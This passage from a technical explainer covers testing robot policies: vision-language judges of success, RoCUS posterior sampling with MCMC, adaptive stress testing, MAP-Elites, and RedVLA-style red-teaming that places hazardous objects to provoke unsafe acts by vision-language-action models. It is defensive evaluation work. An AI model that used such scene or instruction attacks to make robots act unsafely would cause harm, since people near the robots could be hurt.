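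Engineers therefore increasingly give the job to vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. *R2S-Eval* (2026) has such a model compare pairs of videos for movement quality. The paper reports agreement with people's preferences and finds differences that success labels miss. Most of the evidence about these models' reliability, however, concerns the simpler question of whether the robot succeeded.

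*FailBench*, from September 2026, tests 13 models on that question, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of them recorded on real robots. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a small part is fully seated, no model scored above 0.60. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 points.

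Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from. One, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the runs in its test set were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues gave it 30 failures and 30 successes from the same collection, it labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures. An engineer who sees only a judge's plain accuracy can't tell that it labels almost every run a failure.

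An engineer has to measure her judge's bias on her own videos, because she can't assume which way it errs. Navasardyan and colleagues read one model's reasoning and thought the model leaned towards "success" when the evidence was unclear, though they say this reading has no statistical support. *OSCAR* (2026) found the opposite bias in GPT-5, which correctly rejected 90% of failures but recognised only 66% of successes, on 50 clips of each.

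Newer judges do better in familiar settings. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a judge that reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on a robot it had seen in training, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on the same runs. But Chen's judge fell to 78.2% on unfamiliar laboratories and robots, slightly below the 79.4% scored by the model he started from. He also inspected the test sets during development, so the true figures may be slightly lower. Judges also can't determine an outcome that the camera didn't record, and in 65 of 200 videos from the wider robotics community, the person labelling them could not tell whether the robot had succeeded.

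When the behaviour is rare, error rates like these can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose an arm fails in 100 of 2,000 runs, and a judge labels 77% of failures and 77% of successes correctly. It will flag 77 failures and 437 successes, so only 15% of the flagged runs will be real failures. An inspector can spend some hours watching the flagged runs to remove the false alarms, but she will not see the 23 failures that the judge missed.

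Wan and colleagues describe the choice of judge as a trade-off between availability (how little its verdicts cost, and how early and often it can give them) and credibility (how much a high score tells you about the task). People are credible but expensive. Trained models cost less, but their accuracy depends on how closely the new runs resemble their training data. Signals from inside the policy, such as its uncertainty about its next action, cost the least, but they can look fine during a failure that is familiar to the policy. Wan and colleagues conclude that no judge avoids the trade-off, based on a pattern across the methods they survey rather than a measurement. An engineer who works in a simulator can partly avoid it, because a written rule there costs almost nothing and is exact about whatever it covers.

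They also distinguish between judging runs that arose independently of the judge and judging runs found by searching for ones it scores highly. An average error rate is good enough for the first case, but a search tends to find runs that the judge wrongly scores highly. Example-based inspection favours runs with high scores, so it has this problem to some extent. Before relying on a judge, the engineer should label about a hundred of her own runs and count false alarms and misses separately. These should be the same kind of runs she means to inspect, because a judge's accuracy can vary with the kind of run. Wan and colleagues cite a judge whose accuracy differed by eight points between real recordings and generated videos of the same tasks.

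### Finding only what one thought to measure

One objection is that the engineer will find only what she thought to measure. Zhou and colleagues accept that the user has to specify the behaviour of interest.

A broad list of measures answers part of the objection. Once she has the trajectories, computing twenty measures takes little more work than computing one, and a measure can reveal behaviour that nobody had in mind when writing it. Suppose the arm has learned to swing around the spot where the laptop used to stand. Straight-line deviation will be high on tasks where nothing is in the way, so she can find the habit without having imagined it beforehand.

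But she can only detect a behaviour that changes at least one measure on the list. If she takes $x$ to be the position of the hand, all six measures in the table can be identical whether the arm carries a cup upright or tilts it until the coffee spills. A longer list also produces more false leads. If twenty unrelated measures each look unusual by chance 5% of the time, the probability that at least one does is 64%.

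She can find some of the gaps by watching runs she has not selected for anything, since a person may notice a tilting cup without planning to look for it. Thirty such runs have a 96% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in one run in ten, but only a 26% chance of including one that occurs in one run in a hundred. She would need some form of automated search to have a good chance of seeing the rarer behaviour.

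## Sampling typical situations that bring out a chosen behaviour

Suppose the engineer wants to see the cup arm's close passes. Most ordinary tasks wouldn't include any, and a search for the smallest gap might produce a layout that no customer would set up.

RoCUS, a method that Zhou and colleagues proposed, uses posterior sampling to favour tasks that are typical and also bring out the chosen behaviour. It draws each task with probability proportional to how likely the task is, multiplied by how strongly the policy shows the behaviour in it.

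### Giving credit for near misses

Write $p(t)$ for the probability of task $t$ under the task distribution, and $b^*$ for the behaviour value the engineer is looking for. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of tasks and trajectories that have exactly this value:

$$p(t,\tau\mid b=b^*)\ \propto\ p(b=b^*\mid t,\tau)\,p(\tau\mid t)\,p(t).$$

The first factor is 1 if the trajectory has exactly the value $b^*$ and 0 otherwise. The second is the probability of the trajectory given the task, which matters only if the policy or the physics is random. The third gives more weight to likely tasks.

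As with the image classifiers, the sampler can't use exact matching to tell which runs are closer to the target. If a user asks for a gap of exactly 3 cm, runs with gaps of 3.01 cm and 25 cm both score zero. Following the slope of the score doesn't help either because, as Booth and colleagues point out, the slope is zero everywhere off the target.

Zhou and colleagues take over the remedy from that earlier work. They add a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $b$, call the result $\hat b$, and ask for $\hat b=b^*$ instead:

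$$p(t,\tau\mid \hat b=b^*)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{(b(\tau,t)-b^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)p(\tau\mid t)\,p(t).$$

The simulator gives the gap exactly, so the error is fictional. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they use the Bayesian vocabulary "quite liberally". Their prior is the task distribution, and their likelihood measures how well a run matches what the user asked for.

The engineer still has to choose $\sigma$. Booth and colleagues set it by hand, which is manageable for a classifier's confidence because that always lies between 0 and 1. Gaps and jerks come in all sizes and units. In RoCUS the user instead chooses a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the program finds the $\sigma$ for which

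$$\int_{b^*-\sqrt3\sigma}^{b^*+\sqrt3\sigma}p(b)\,db=\alpha,$$

where $p(b)$ is the distribution of the behaviour value over ordinary runs. The $\sqrt3$ is there because a flat distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ extends $\sqrt3\sigma$ to either side of its centre. If the weight were flat like this instead of bell-shaped, the sampler would keep exactly the share $\alpha$ of ordinary runs that lie nearest the target. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe $\alpha$ as the "volume" of the sample. Its meaning doesn't depend on whether the engineer measures in centimetres or metres.

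For the cup arm, suppose the smallest gap $g$ is spread evenly between 0 and 30 cm over ordinary tasks, and the engineer asks for a gap of 0 with $\alpha=0.1$. The window must contain a tenth of the runs, and no gap is negative, so it extends from 0 up to 3 cm. Setting $\sqrt3\sigma=3$ gives $\sigma=1.73$ cm and a weight of $e^{-g^2/6}$. A run that just touches the laptop has weight 1, a 3 cm pass has 0.22, and a 6 cm pass has 0.0025. In the resulting sample, the gap averages 1.4 cm, and 92% of the runs come within 3 cm, compared with 10% of ordinary runs.

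Likely tasks still have an advantage. A 0.5 cm pass has 4.3 times the weight of a 3 cm pass, but if the layout that produces the 3 cm pass is ten times as common, the 3 cm pass will be sampled more often.

In practice she won't know $p(b)$ and has to estimate it from ordinary rollouts. With 1,000 pilot runs, she can take the 100th smallest gap and divide it by $\sqrt3$. If she wanted $\alpha=0.001$, this estimate would depend on a single run, so she would need a larger pilot.

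Zhou and colleagues call this matching mode. It works for any target value, but the sample is poorly focused if the policy never comes near the target. Suppose the arm's gaps are spread evenly between 20 and 50 cm, and the engineer asks for 0. The window must reach 23 cm to include the nearest tenth of the runs, so $\sigma$ grows to 13.3 cm, and only 37% of the sampled runs fall within that tenth. If she asks for 20 cm instead, the share returns to 92%, so checking the pilot runs before setting the target is useful.

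### Asking for as much as possible

Sometimes there is no natural target. An engineer who wants jerky runs wants as much jerk as she can get, and it is hard to measure a distance from infinity. For this case RoCUS has a maximal mode, which first rescales the behaviour value:

$$b_0=\frac{b-\mathbb{E}[b]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{V}[b]}},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b_0}}.$$

Here $b_0$ is the number of standard deviations by which a run exceeds the average, and $\beta$ squeezes this into the range from 0 to 1. The sampler aims for $\beta=1$ with a normal error as before, and $\sigma$ is chosen so that a share $\alpha$ of ordinary runs has $\beta$ between $1-\sqrt3\sigma$ and 1. To look for small values, the engineer negates the behaviour function.

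Suppose jerk is normally distributed over ordinary runs, with mean 10 m/s³ and standard deviation 4 m/s³, and $\alpha=0.1$. Then $\sigma$ is about 0.125. Runs with jerks of 10, 14, 18 and 22 m/s³ have weights of about 0.0004, 0.10, 0.64 and 0.93. Runs at 22 m/s³ have less than 1.5 times the weight of runs at 18 m/s³ but are about twelve times rarer, so the sample will consist mainly of clearly jerky runs, with few extreme ones.

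### The sampling loop

The formulas give only relative weights. Converting them to probabilities would require adding up the weights of all possible tasks, and therefore running the policy on every one. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics, avoids this because it only compares the weights of two tasks at a time.

1. Start from a random task $t$, run the policy on it, and multiply the task's probability by the weight of its behaviour. Call the product $w$.
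2. Propose a new task $t'$ by changing $t$ slightly, for example by nudging the mark and the laptop a few centimetres.
3. Run the policy on $t'$ and compute $w'$ in the same way.
4. Move to $t'$ with probability $\min(1,a)$, where
$$a=\frac{w'\,q(t\mid t')}{w\,q(t'\mid t)}$$
and $q(t'\mid t)$ is the probability of proposing $t'$ from $t$. Otherwise stay at $t$.
5. Record the current task, whether or not it is new, and go back to step 2.

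If a proposal from $t$ to $t'$ is as likely as one from $t'$ to $t$, the two $q$ terms cancel. Otherwise, they correct for the difference. For example, Zhou and colleagues moved each obstacle point by a normally distributed amount but kept it inside a square, so a point near the edge was more likely to move inwards than outwards.

In the cup example, suppose all tasks are equally likely and the proposals are symmetric. A move from a task with a 6 cm gap to one with a 3 cm gap is always accepted, because the weight rises. A move from 3 to 4 cm is accepted with probability $e^{-(16-9)/6}=0.31$, and one from 3 to 6 cm with probability $e^{-(36-9)/6}=0.011$. If the 4 cm task is only half as likely as the current one, the acceptance probability drops from 0.31 to 0.16. The sampler therefore mostly samples close passes in likely layouts, but it sometimes accepts a wider gap. This lets it reach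 other close passes, whereas a program that accepted only improvements would stay at the first one it found.

The engineer needs to keep the repeats in step 5 because they give each task its proper share of the sample. The sampler rejects most moves away from a task that produces a very close pass, so it records that task several times in a row.

Each task depends directly only on the one before it. A sequence like this is a Markov chain, which gives this family of methods its name, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The first part of the chain mostly reflects where it started, so users discard it as "burn-in". They may also keep only every tenth sample, say, so that neighbours in the final list are less alike.

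### Policies that act at random

If the policy is random, the formula needs $p(\tau\mid t)$, the probability of the particular trajectory, which is usually impossible to calculate directly.

RoCUS handles this by sampling the policy's random numbers along with the task. Suppose a policy adds normally distributed noise to each movement. Once the simulator has fixed the noise values $u$, the trajectory $\tau(t,u)$ is fixed too, and $p(u)$ is easy to compute. The sampler can then draw pairs from

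$$p(t,u\mid\hat b=b^*)\ \propto\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{(b(\tau(t,u),t)-b^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)p(u)\,p(t).$$

It proposes a new task and new noise together and accepts or rejects them as a pair.

One controller that Zhou and colleagues studied, a rapidly-exploring random tree, was harder to fit into this scheme. This planner grows branching paths through randomly chosen positions until one branch reaches the target, so nobody knows beforehand how many positions it will need. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the positions in a list and extend it only when the planner needs more. Each later proposal shifts every position already in the list by a small random amount.

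An example from a stochastic policy consists of a task and one draw of random numbers. A close pass may result from an unlucky draw in an ordinary layout, so the engineer should rerun the task with new random numbers before attributing the close pass to the layout.

The same approach works for random physics if the simulator exposes its random numbers and their probabilities. These aren't available in the real world, so for real robots Zhou and colleagues suggest treating one run as if it were the only possible one, averaging the behaviour over several runs, or using a kind of MCMC that doesn't need the probabilities. They didn't try any of these, and the physics in their experiments was not random.

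### Costs and results

Each sampling run in RoCUS collected 10,000 samples and discarded the first 5,000. It generally took one to three hours on a computer with one consumer graphics card, or roughly 0.4 to 1.1 seconds per sample. The neural networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. If a rollout took 30 seconds, as it might with a large vision-language-action policy, 10,000 rollouts would take three and a half days on one simulator.

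Zhou and colleagues note that the method does not require simulation and that a reaching task is easy to set up with a real arm. However, at a minute per run, 10,000 runs would take a week of continuous operation.

Several computers can run separate chains in parallel, but each chain needs its own burn-in. Ten chains that each discard their first 5,000 samples would need 55,000 rollouts to keep 5,000 samples in total. Zhou and colleagues say they chose these numbers conservatively, so a shorter burn-in may often be enough.

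Comparing the average behaviour in the sampled runs with the average in ordinary runs shows whether the samples bring out the chosen behaviour. This was done for seven searches on each of three controllers, and all 21 averages moved in the intended direction. Some of these results are below. The formula-based controller is of the same type as the one that struggled with the table divider.

| Setting | Looking for | Controller | Ordinary average | Sampled average |
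|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Small deviation from a straight line | Formula | 0.256 | 0.084 |
| Arena | Small deviation from a straight line | Imitation-trained network | 0.378 | 0.301 |
| Arena | Large obstacle clearance | Formula | 0.309 | 0.611 |
| Arena | Large obstacle clearance | Imitation-trained network | 0.262 | 0.387 |
| Arm | Short hand path | Reinforcement-trained network | 0.958 | 0.691 |
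| Arm | Short hand path | Random tree | 3.741 | 1.192 |
| Arm | Small deviation from a straight line | Formula | 0.980 | 0.913 |

The shift ranges from 7% in the last row to almost a doubling in the third. A small shift could mean that the sampler did poorly or that the controller rarely produces the target behaviour, and the averages alone don't show which. In the last row the target was a deviation of 0, which an arm that has to get around a divider probably can't reach, so the sample may have lost focus as described above.

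### Why not just keep the most extreme runs?

A simpler method is to run $N$ ordinary tasks and keep the $k$ in which the behaviour is strongest. Zhou and colleagues compared this with RoCUS by using both to find nearly straight paths of the formula-based controller in the arena. RoCUS's samples showed a corridor along the diagonal from start to goal, with obstacles on both sides and some more at the two ends. The top $k$ runs did not show the corridor when $N$ was small. When $N$ was large, they showed a completely open corridor, with no obstacles at its ends.

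The same thing would happen with the cup. If the engineer keeps the 20 closest passes out of 100, they will include gaps up to about 6 cm, and many won't look like close passes. If she keeps the 20 closest out of 10,000, all the gaps will be below about 0.06 cm, and they may all come from the most dangerous kind of layout. The cut-off also treats every run inside it alike and discards runs that narrowly miss it.

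The engineer can avoid most of these problems with a fixed $k$ without using a Markov chain. If she always keeps the closest tenth of the runs, the cut-off stays near 3 cm however many tasks she tries, and $k/N$ effectively serves as $\alpha$. She can also soften the cut-off by keeping each ordinary run with probability $e^{-g^2/6}$. This is rejection sampling, and it produces independent draws from exactly the distribution that RoCUS targets. Zhou and colleagues dismiss rejection sampling for the exact-match formula, where it would keep no runs, but it works when near misses also count.

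In the cup example it keeps about 7% of the runs, so 10,000 rollouts give about 720 independent examples. The Markov chain gives 5,000 samples for the same number of rollouts, but neighbouring samples resemble each other. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that the usual standard error for independent samples doesn't apply to a chain unless this dependence is negligible. For example, if the correlation between samples $n$ steps apart is $0.9^n$, then 5,000 of them estimate an average about as precisely as 260 independent ones.

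Rejection sampling may well be the better choice for a behaviour that appears in a tenth of all runs. It needs no burn-in, can't get stuck, and can be split across any number of machines. The chain becomes worthwhile when the behaviour is rare. With $\alpha=0.001$, rejection sampling would keep about 7 runs out of 10,000, whereas a chain that has found the close passes can stay near them.

### When the chain misses something

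A chain mixes slowly if it takes many steps to explore the distribution. Slow mixing wastes rollouts on near-duplicates, and in the worst case the chain never reaches a whole group of relevant tasks.

Suppose the cup arm passes close to the laptop in two groups of layouts, those with the mark to the right of the laptop and those with the mark behind the screen. In the layouts between these groups, it passes 12 cm away. The chain accepts a step from a 3 cm pass to a 12 cm one with probability $e^{-22.5}$, about one in six billion. Unless a proposal jumps directly from one group to the other, the chain will stay in the group it found first, and the engineer will wrongly conclude that only one kind of layout is dangerous.

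Zhou and colleagues checked their chains by plotting the behaviour value at every step, and concluded from the plots that 10,000 samples were more than enough. Such a plot makes it easy to see when a chain is drifting slowly. But if two groups of runs have similar behaviour values, the plot looks the same whether the chain visited both groups or only one. The engineer should therefore also plot features of the tasks themselves, such as which side of the laptop the mark was on.

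In the arm experiment, the two boxes of target points were 10 cm apart, and each proposal moved the target sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 cm. From the inner edge of a box, about a quarter of the proposals land in the other box, but from the middle only about one in 1,700 does. The faulty controller was found to succeed only on the left, but a chain stuck on the left would produce the same result. After the repair, the sampled targets lay on both sides, so the chain evidently could cross, and the finding is probably genuine.

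The standard check is to restart the chain several times from different random tasks, as Zhou and colleagues did for the network that kept left in the arena. If the chains end up in different places, at least some of them are stuck. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if only 5% of random starts lead to a particular group of tasks, ten restarts will all miss it 60% of the time. The restarts also don't show how important each group is, because the number of stuck chains in a group depends on where they began.

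Among the 1,000 ordinary tasks in the pilot runs, about 100 will have gaps below 3 cm, and these are independent of one another. A group that accounts for 5% of the close passes has only a 0.6% chance of being absent from all 100. The engineer can compare the chains' output with these runs and start some of the chains from them.

A sampler may also contain a programming error. *Testing MCMC code* (2014), a tutorial, warns that these programs are prone to fail silently. Their output is random, so there is no single correct answer to compare it with, and a sampler that works on a small problem can fail completely on a large one. The tutorial recommends small tests of individual parts. The cup example can serve as a test of the whole loop. The engineer replaces the policy with a formula that produces gaps spread evenly from 0 to 30 cm, then checks that the sampled gaps average 1.4 cm and that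 92% are below 3 cm.

A chain that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Booth and colleagues searched for images of handwritten digits that a classifier would predict as ambiguous between two digits. They used a network that generates sharp, realistic digits, and the search rarely succeeded. Either the sampler couldn't explore that network's images, or the classifier rarely made ambiguous predictions for sharp ones. To find out which, they trained a second classifier to make ambiguous predictions on purpose, for example between 0 and 1 whenever it was shown a 0. With this classifier, the sampler found ambiguous images for all ten pairs they tried, so they concluded that the first classifier did rarely make ambiguous predictions for sharp images.

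The cup engineer could usefully copy this test by altering her policy to pass close to the laptop in a layout she chooses, then checking whether the sampler finds that layout. But she should make the planted behaviour about as rare as the one she is worried about. The second classifier was ambiguous about almost every digit, so its ambiguous images were easy to find, and the test didn't show that the sampler could find them if they were rare.

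### Later samplers

RoCUS is about five years old. The MIT news article *More transparency and understanding into machine behaviors* described it as "still in a testing phase". The evidence for it comes from small controllers in two simulated settings, where a task took three numbers to describe for the arm and 30 for the arena. A kitchen scene for a camera-based policy takes many more, including the position of every object and the lighting. Booth and colleagues called MCMC in high-dimensional spaces an open problem. Random steps become inefficient there because few of the possible directions are useful.

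Much of the later work looks for failures instead of a behaviour the user chooses, but its samplers address the same weaknesses. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the distribution to guide its steps. They ran several chains to capture separate groups of failures, and reported better efficiency and coverage than methods that treat the system as a black box. This method requires the simulator to calculate how a small change in the task would change the outcome, which many simulators can't do.

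Another improvement, tempering, addresses the missed groups by starting from the ordinary task distribution and gradually adding the preference for failures. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) uses this method and cites RoCUS as an earlier sampler that works without slopes. For the cup, tempering would mean using the weight $e^{-\tau g^2/6}$ and raising $\tau$ (here a number, not a trajectory) from 0 to 1. At $\tau=0.1$, the step from 3 cm to 12 cm that had a one in six billion chance of being accepted is accepted 11% of the time. The sampler can therefore spread over both groups before steps between them become rare. However, *RADIUM* moves only 5 or 10 candidates through this process at once, so it could still miss a small group.

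Dawson and colleagues also compared versions with and without slopes by using the failures each one sampled to repair the policies. Slopes gave lower failure rates on tasks without cameras. On tasks with cameras, they helped only in some cases, and calculating them made simulating a drone flight take more than four times as long. Because the comparison measured how well each version repaired policies, it is only indirect evidence about which one found more kinds of failure. They also tested the slope-based version on a small real car, where failures it had predicted in simulation occurred.

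*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) uses MCMC samples to train a generator of likely failures, which then helps to estimate how often the system fails. The posterior samples alone don't give that frequency, because the sampler is designed to make the behaviour common.

A diffusion model, a network that produces examples by removing noise step by step, can also replace the Markov chain. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains one to generate disturbances such as sensor errors. The method runs the system under ordinary disturbances, trains the model on those that came closest to causing a failure, uses it to generate new ones that come closer still, and repeats.

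In one test, the system was a simulated lunar lander, and 400 numbers described each disturbance. The lander fails about once in two million ordinary runs. To get real failures for comparison, the researchers ran two billion simulations, which took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. After the diffusion model was trained on 100,000 simulations, two thirds of the disturbances it generated caused a failure, and 88% of the real failures had a generated one close by. Adaptive stress testing, which trains a policy to provoke the most likely failure, covered 3%. The lander's failures formed two groups, so the test measured whether a method could find both. In the largest test, on an F-16 autopilot with 1,200 numbers per disturbance, the model covered 98%, but the researchers found no separate groups of failures, so that test couldn't measure this. Neither test included a Markov chain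 sampler, so they don't show how much better the diffusion model is than a method like RoCUS.

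## Searching for failures in simulators, edited images and world models

A failure search looks for tasks or disturbances that make a policy fail. If the engineer used posterior sampling on the cup arm, she would see close passes in likely layouts. A failure search can find accidents too rare to turn up in such a sample, but she has to define failure beforehand, and a failure she finds shows only that the arm can fail that way, not how often it will.

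### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. A disturbance is anything outside the policy's control, such as a sensor error or a bump to the desk. Write $x_i$ for the disturbance at step $i$, $s_i$ for the state in which it occurs, and $E$ for the set of states that count as failures. The objective, which *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) sets out in words, is then

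$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \prod_{i=1}^{T}p(x_i\mid s_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad s_{\text{end}}\in E.$$

A second program, the solver, uses reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the solver needs the simulator to return only the probability of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred at each step. It can therefore test a policy without access to the policy's workings.

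The solver's reward adds up the logarithms of the probabilities, since maximising this sum is the same as maximising the product. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the reward usually adds nothing for reaching a failure, but if a run ends without one, it subtracts the miss distance $d$, which is how far the run was from failing, so near misses are penalised less. The engineer has to check the scale of $d$. If it is in metres and never exceeds 0.1, the solver may get the highest reward by hardly disturbing the arm, because the penalty for missing is smaller than the reward lost by choosing an improbable disturbance.

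The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, and found several categories of near mid-air collision in simulated encounters. The researchers reported these to the ACAS X team, and the results became part of the system's certification case. They also ran a version that stress-tests a new system relative to an old one, which helps when neither system can avoid some failures.

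*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that a solver based on deep reinforcement learning reached more probable failures than one based on tree search, with less computation. It also listed a tighter definition of the events of interest as further work. With a loose definition, the solver will return events that fit the definition but are not failures of the car, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a parked car when every contact counts as a collision.

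Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem by looking for boundary states, where an accident is still avoidable but one wrong action makes it inevitable. Their program plays the video game Super Mario Bros. by trial and error, backing up whenever it reaches an unsafe state, until it completes a level. They then start the learned player at or near the places where the program had to back up, which mark the boundary. They don't start it beyond the boundary because it would lose from there however well it had been trained, so the test wouldn't help assess what it has learned.

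A similar test for the cup arm would start with the cup moving towards the laptop, but far enough away that the arm can still stop. The arm might never reach that position by its own movements, so a failure there is less worrying than one that it does reach that way.

### Why one failure comes back many times

Adaptive stress testing has a single best answer, which a perfect solver returns every time. Suppose the cup arm has to pass between the laptop and a lamp. At each of ten steps before the gap, vibration pushes the cup sideways by a random distance, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The cup touches the laptop if the pushes add up to 10 cm or more to the right, and the lamp if they add up to 11 cm or more to the left.

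The most probable sequence that hits the laptop is ten pushes of 1 cm to the right, with a probability density proportional to $e^{-10\times1^2/2}=e^{-5}$. The most probable sequence that hits the lamp is ten pushes of 1.1 cm to the left, with a density proportional to $e^{-6.05}$, about a third as high. The solver should therefore always return the laptop collision. The total push has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ cm, and calculating the two tails of its distribution gives 24% of all collisions as lamp collisions, which an engineer who relied on the search would miss.

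Restarting the solver won't help if it finds the true maximum each time. An imperfect solver may sometimes find the lamp collision instead. But once it has found the laptop collision, it tends to stay near it, because slight variations score almost as well and it would have to go through many runs without a collision to reach the lamp. A log of 1,000 failures can therefore contain 1,000 slight variations of the same failure. This may be why adaptive stress testing covered so few of the real failures in the earlier lunar lander test.

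The most probable failure can also look unlike any failure that will happen. Ten pushes of exactly 1 cm have a higher probability density than any other sequence that hits the laptop, but real pushes would be uneven, perhaps 2.3 cm and then −0.4 cm. The engineer could wrongly conclude from the solver's answer that she should guard against a slow, steady drift.

### Searching for different failures

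Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a tester should look for different failures rather than as many as possible. A hundred versions of the same crash may have one cause and need one repair. A varied set of failures shows the range of wrong decisions the policy can make and roughly indicates how much of its behaviour the test has covered.

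They adapt a family of methods called quality diversity, which engineers had mainly used to find many different ways for a robot to do a task well. The simplest version, MAP-Elites, describes each run by two behaviour values and divides their range into a grid. In each cell $c$ it keeps only the task on which the policy did worst,

$$t^*_c=\arg\min_{t\,:\,b(t)\in c}R(t),$$

where $b(t)$ gives the two behaviour values and $R(t)$ is the total reward that the policy earned on task $t$. The program begins with random tasks. It then repeatedly picks a stored task, changes it slightly, runs the policy, and stores the result if the cell was empty or held a better run. At the end, the tester keeps the stored tasks on which the policy actually failed.

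For the cup arm, one axis could be the cup's height when it is nearest to the laptop, and the other its speed at that moment. Each cell would keep the run in which the cup came closest to the laptop. A slow pass low over the keyboard and a fast pass by the top of the screen would then fall in different cells, so neither would replace the other.

Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with random testing on three simulated tasks, giving each method 5,000 runs and repeating the comparison with ten random seeds. MAP-Elites found about three times as many failures as random testing with a lunar lander, 30% more with a two-legged walker, and up to 12% more with a taxi that carries passengers around a grid. A variant that looked only for new behaviour and ignored the reward did better than MAP-Elites on the walker, but found 23% fewer failures than random testing on the taxi task.

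The evidence that MAP-Elites finds more varied failures than random testing is weaker than the evidence that it finds more failures. On the lander task, it filled nearly three times as many cells with failures as random testing did. The difference was not significant on the other two tasks, so the extra failures it found on the walker task (30% more than random testing) were mostly of kinds that random testing also found.

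Even on the lander task, how varied the failures are depends on how one measures variety. The grid recorded where and how fast the lander first touched the ground. By that measure the failures were diverse, but their final states were up to 30% less spread out than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the lander touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. Whether an engineer should count these as many failures or one depends on whether the aim is to repair the touchdown or the slide.

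The choice of axes matters as much here as the choice of behaviour function does in ordinary sampling. The number of axes matters too. A grid of 50 by 50 has 2,500 cells, so a budget of 5,000 runs allows an average of two per cell. A third axis of 50 would raise the total to 125,000 cells, and most would stay empty whatever the policy could do. An empty cell therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is impossible. The number of filled cells also doesn't measure how common failure is, because each holds one example however often the failure happens.

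### Policies that take images and instructions

For a vision-language-action policy, the task includes everything the cameras can see and every way a person might phrase the request. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, vary the scene and keep the wording fixed. They take a tabletop task that the policy normally does well, add one hazardous or fragile object, and search for a position of that object that leads to an unsafe act. They state the general problem as

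$$\max_{s_0'}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J_C(\tau)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[J_R(\tau)\big]\ge\delta,$$

where $s_0'$ is the altered starting scene, $J_C$ measures how badly the run $\tau$ breaks a safety rule, $J_R$ measures progress on the task, and $\delta$ is the progress that counts as success. The constraint is there to keep the task feasible. Unlike the objective of adaptive stress testing, this one has no term for how probable the scene is.

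The search for object positions starts from where the robot's hand goes in ordinary runs, because an object at the edge of the table would just be background. It then adjusts the position after each run, for at most ten rounds, and rejects physically impossible positions.

*RedVLA* tested six policies in the LIBERO simulator. The share of runs with the intended unsafe act ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. Rules about a single moment, such as a collision, were broken most often, at over 95% on average, followed by rules about repeated events at 88.9% and rules about the order of events at 66.1%. In most unsafe runs the robot either finished its task or handled the right objects, so most unsafe acts did not come from policies that had stopped working altogether.

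The search was free to put the object in the worst place it could find, so these percentages are not accident rates. But even before the search moved anything, the starting positions led to the unsafe act in 39% to 57% of single trials, depending on the policy. Positions tuned to one policy also raised these rates for the other policies, by about ten percentage points on average. Much of the danger therefore seems to come from the layout, and less from the quirks of any one policy.

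Within each family of policies, the version that did better on ordinary tasks was also unsafe more often. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary runs and had an unsafe-act rate of 90.5%, compared with 76.5% and 64.9% for OpenVLA. *RedVLA* describes this as a trade-off between performance and safety. A simpler explanation is that the search puts the object where a competent arm will go, and a less competent arm often doesn't get there. If so, the better policy is no less careful than the other. One could test this by counting unsafe acts only in runs where the hand came within reach of the object.

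In one of the ten groups of scenes, none of the six policies completed the task in any run. The paper attributes this to the policies going for the hazardous object instead of the right one. That is plausible, but the scenes may also have violated the feasibility constraint, so an engineer copying the method should have a person or a planning program complete such a task once before blaming the policy.

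Instruction wording needs its own tests. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, test how policies handle unfamiliar instructions, entirely in simulation. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, varied the instructions to a two-armed robot in four ways: rephrasing them, adding typing errors ("put the brwn bar into the top pckt of the lnch bag"), translating them, for example into Spanish, and making them more or less specific. Together with changes to the objects and the background, this gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The team compares policies by their success rates over all 80, which measure general competence but don't isolate the effect of a typing error. An engineer can isolate that effect by running the same scene with both wordings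 and comparing the pairs.

A policy that ignores its instruction will pass all of these tests, because rephrasing the instruction can't change what the policy does. OpenVLA-OFT, which kept going to the usual place when asked for a different object, would presumably have passed a test with instructions in Spanish. The engineer therefore needs two kinds of changed instruction, one that should leave the movement as it was and one that should alter it.

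### Predicting failure from edited photographs

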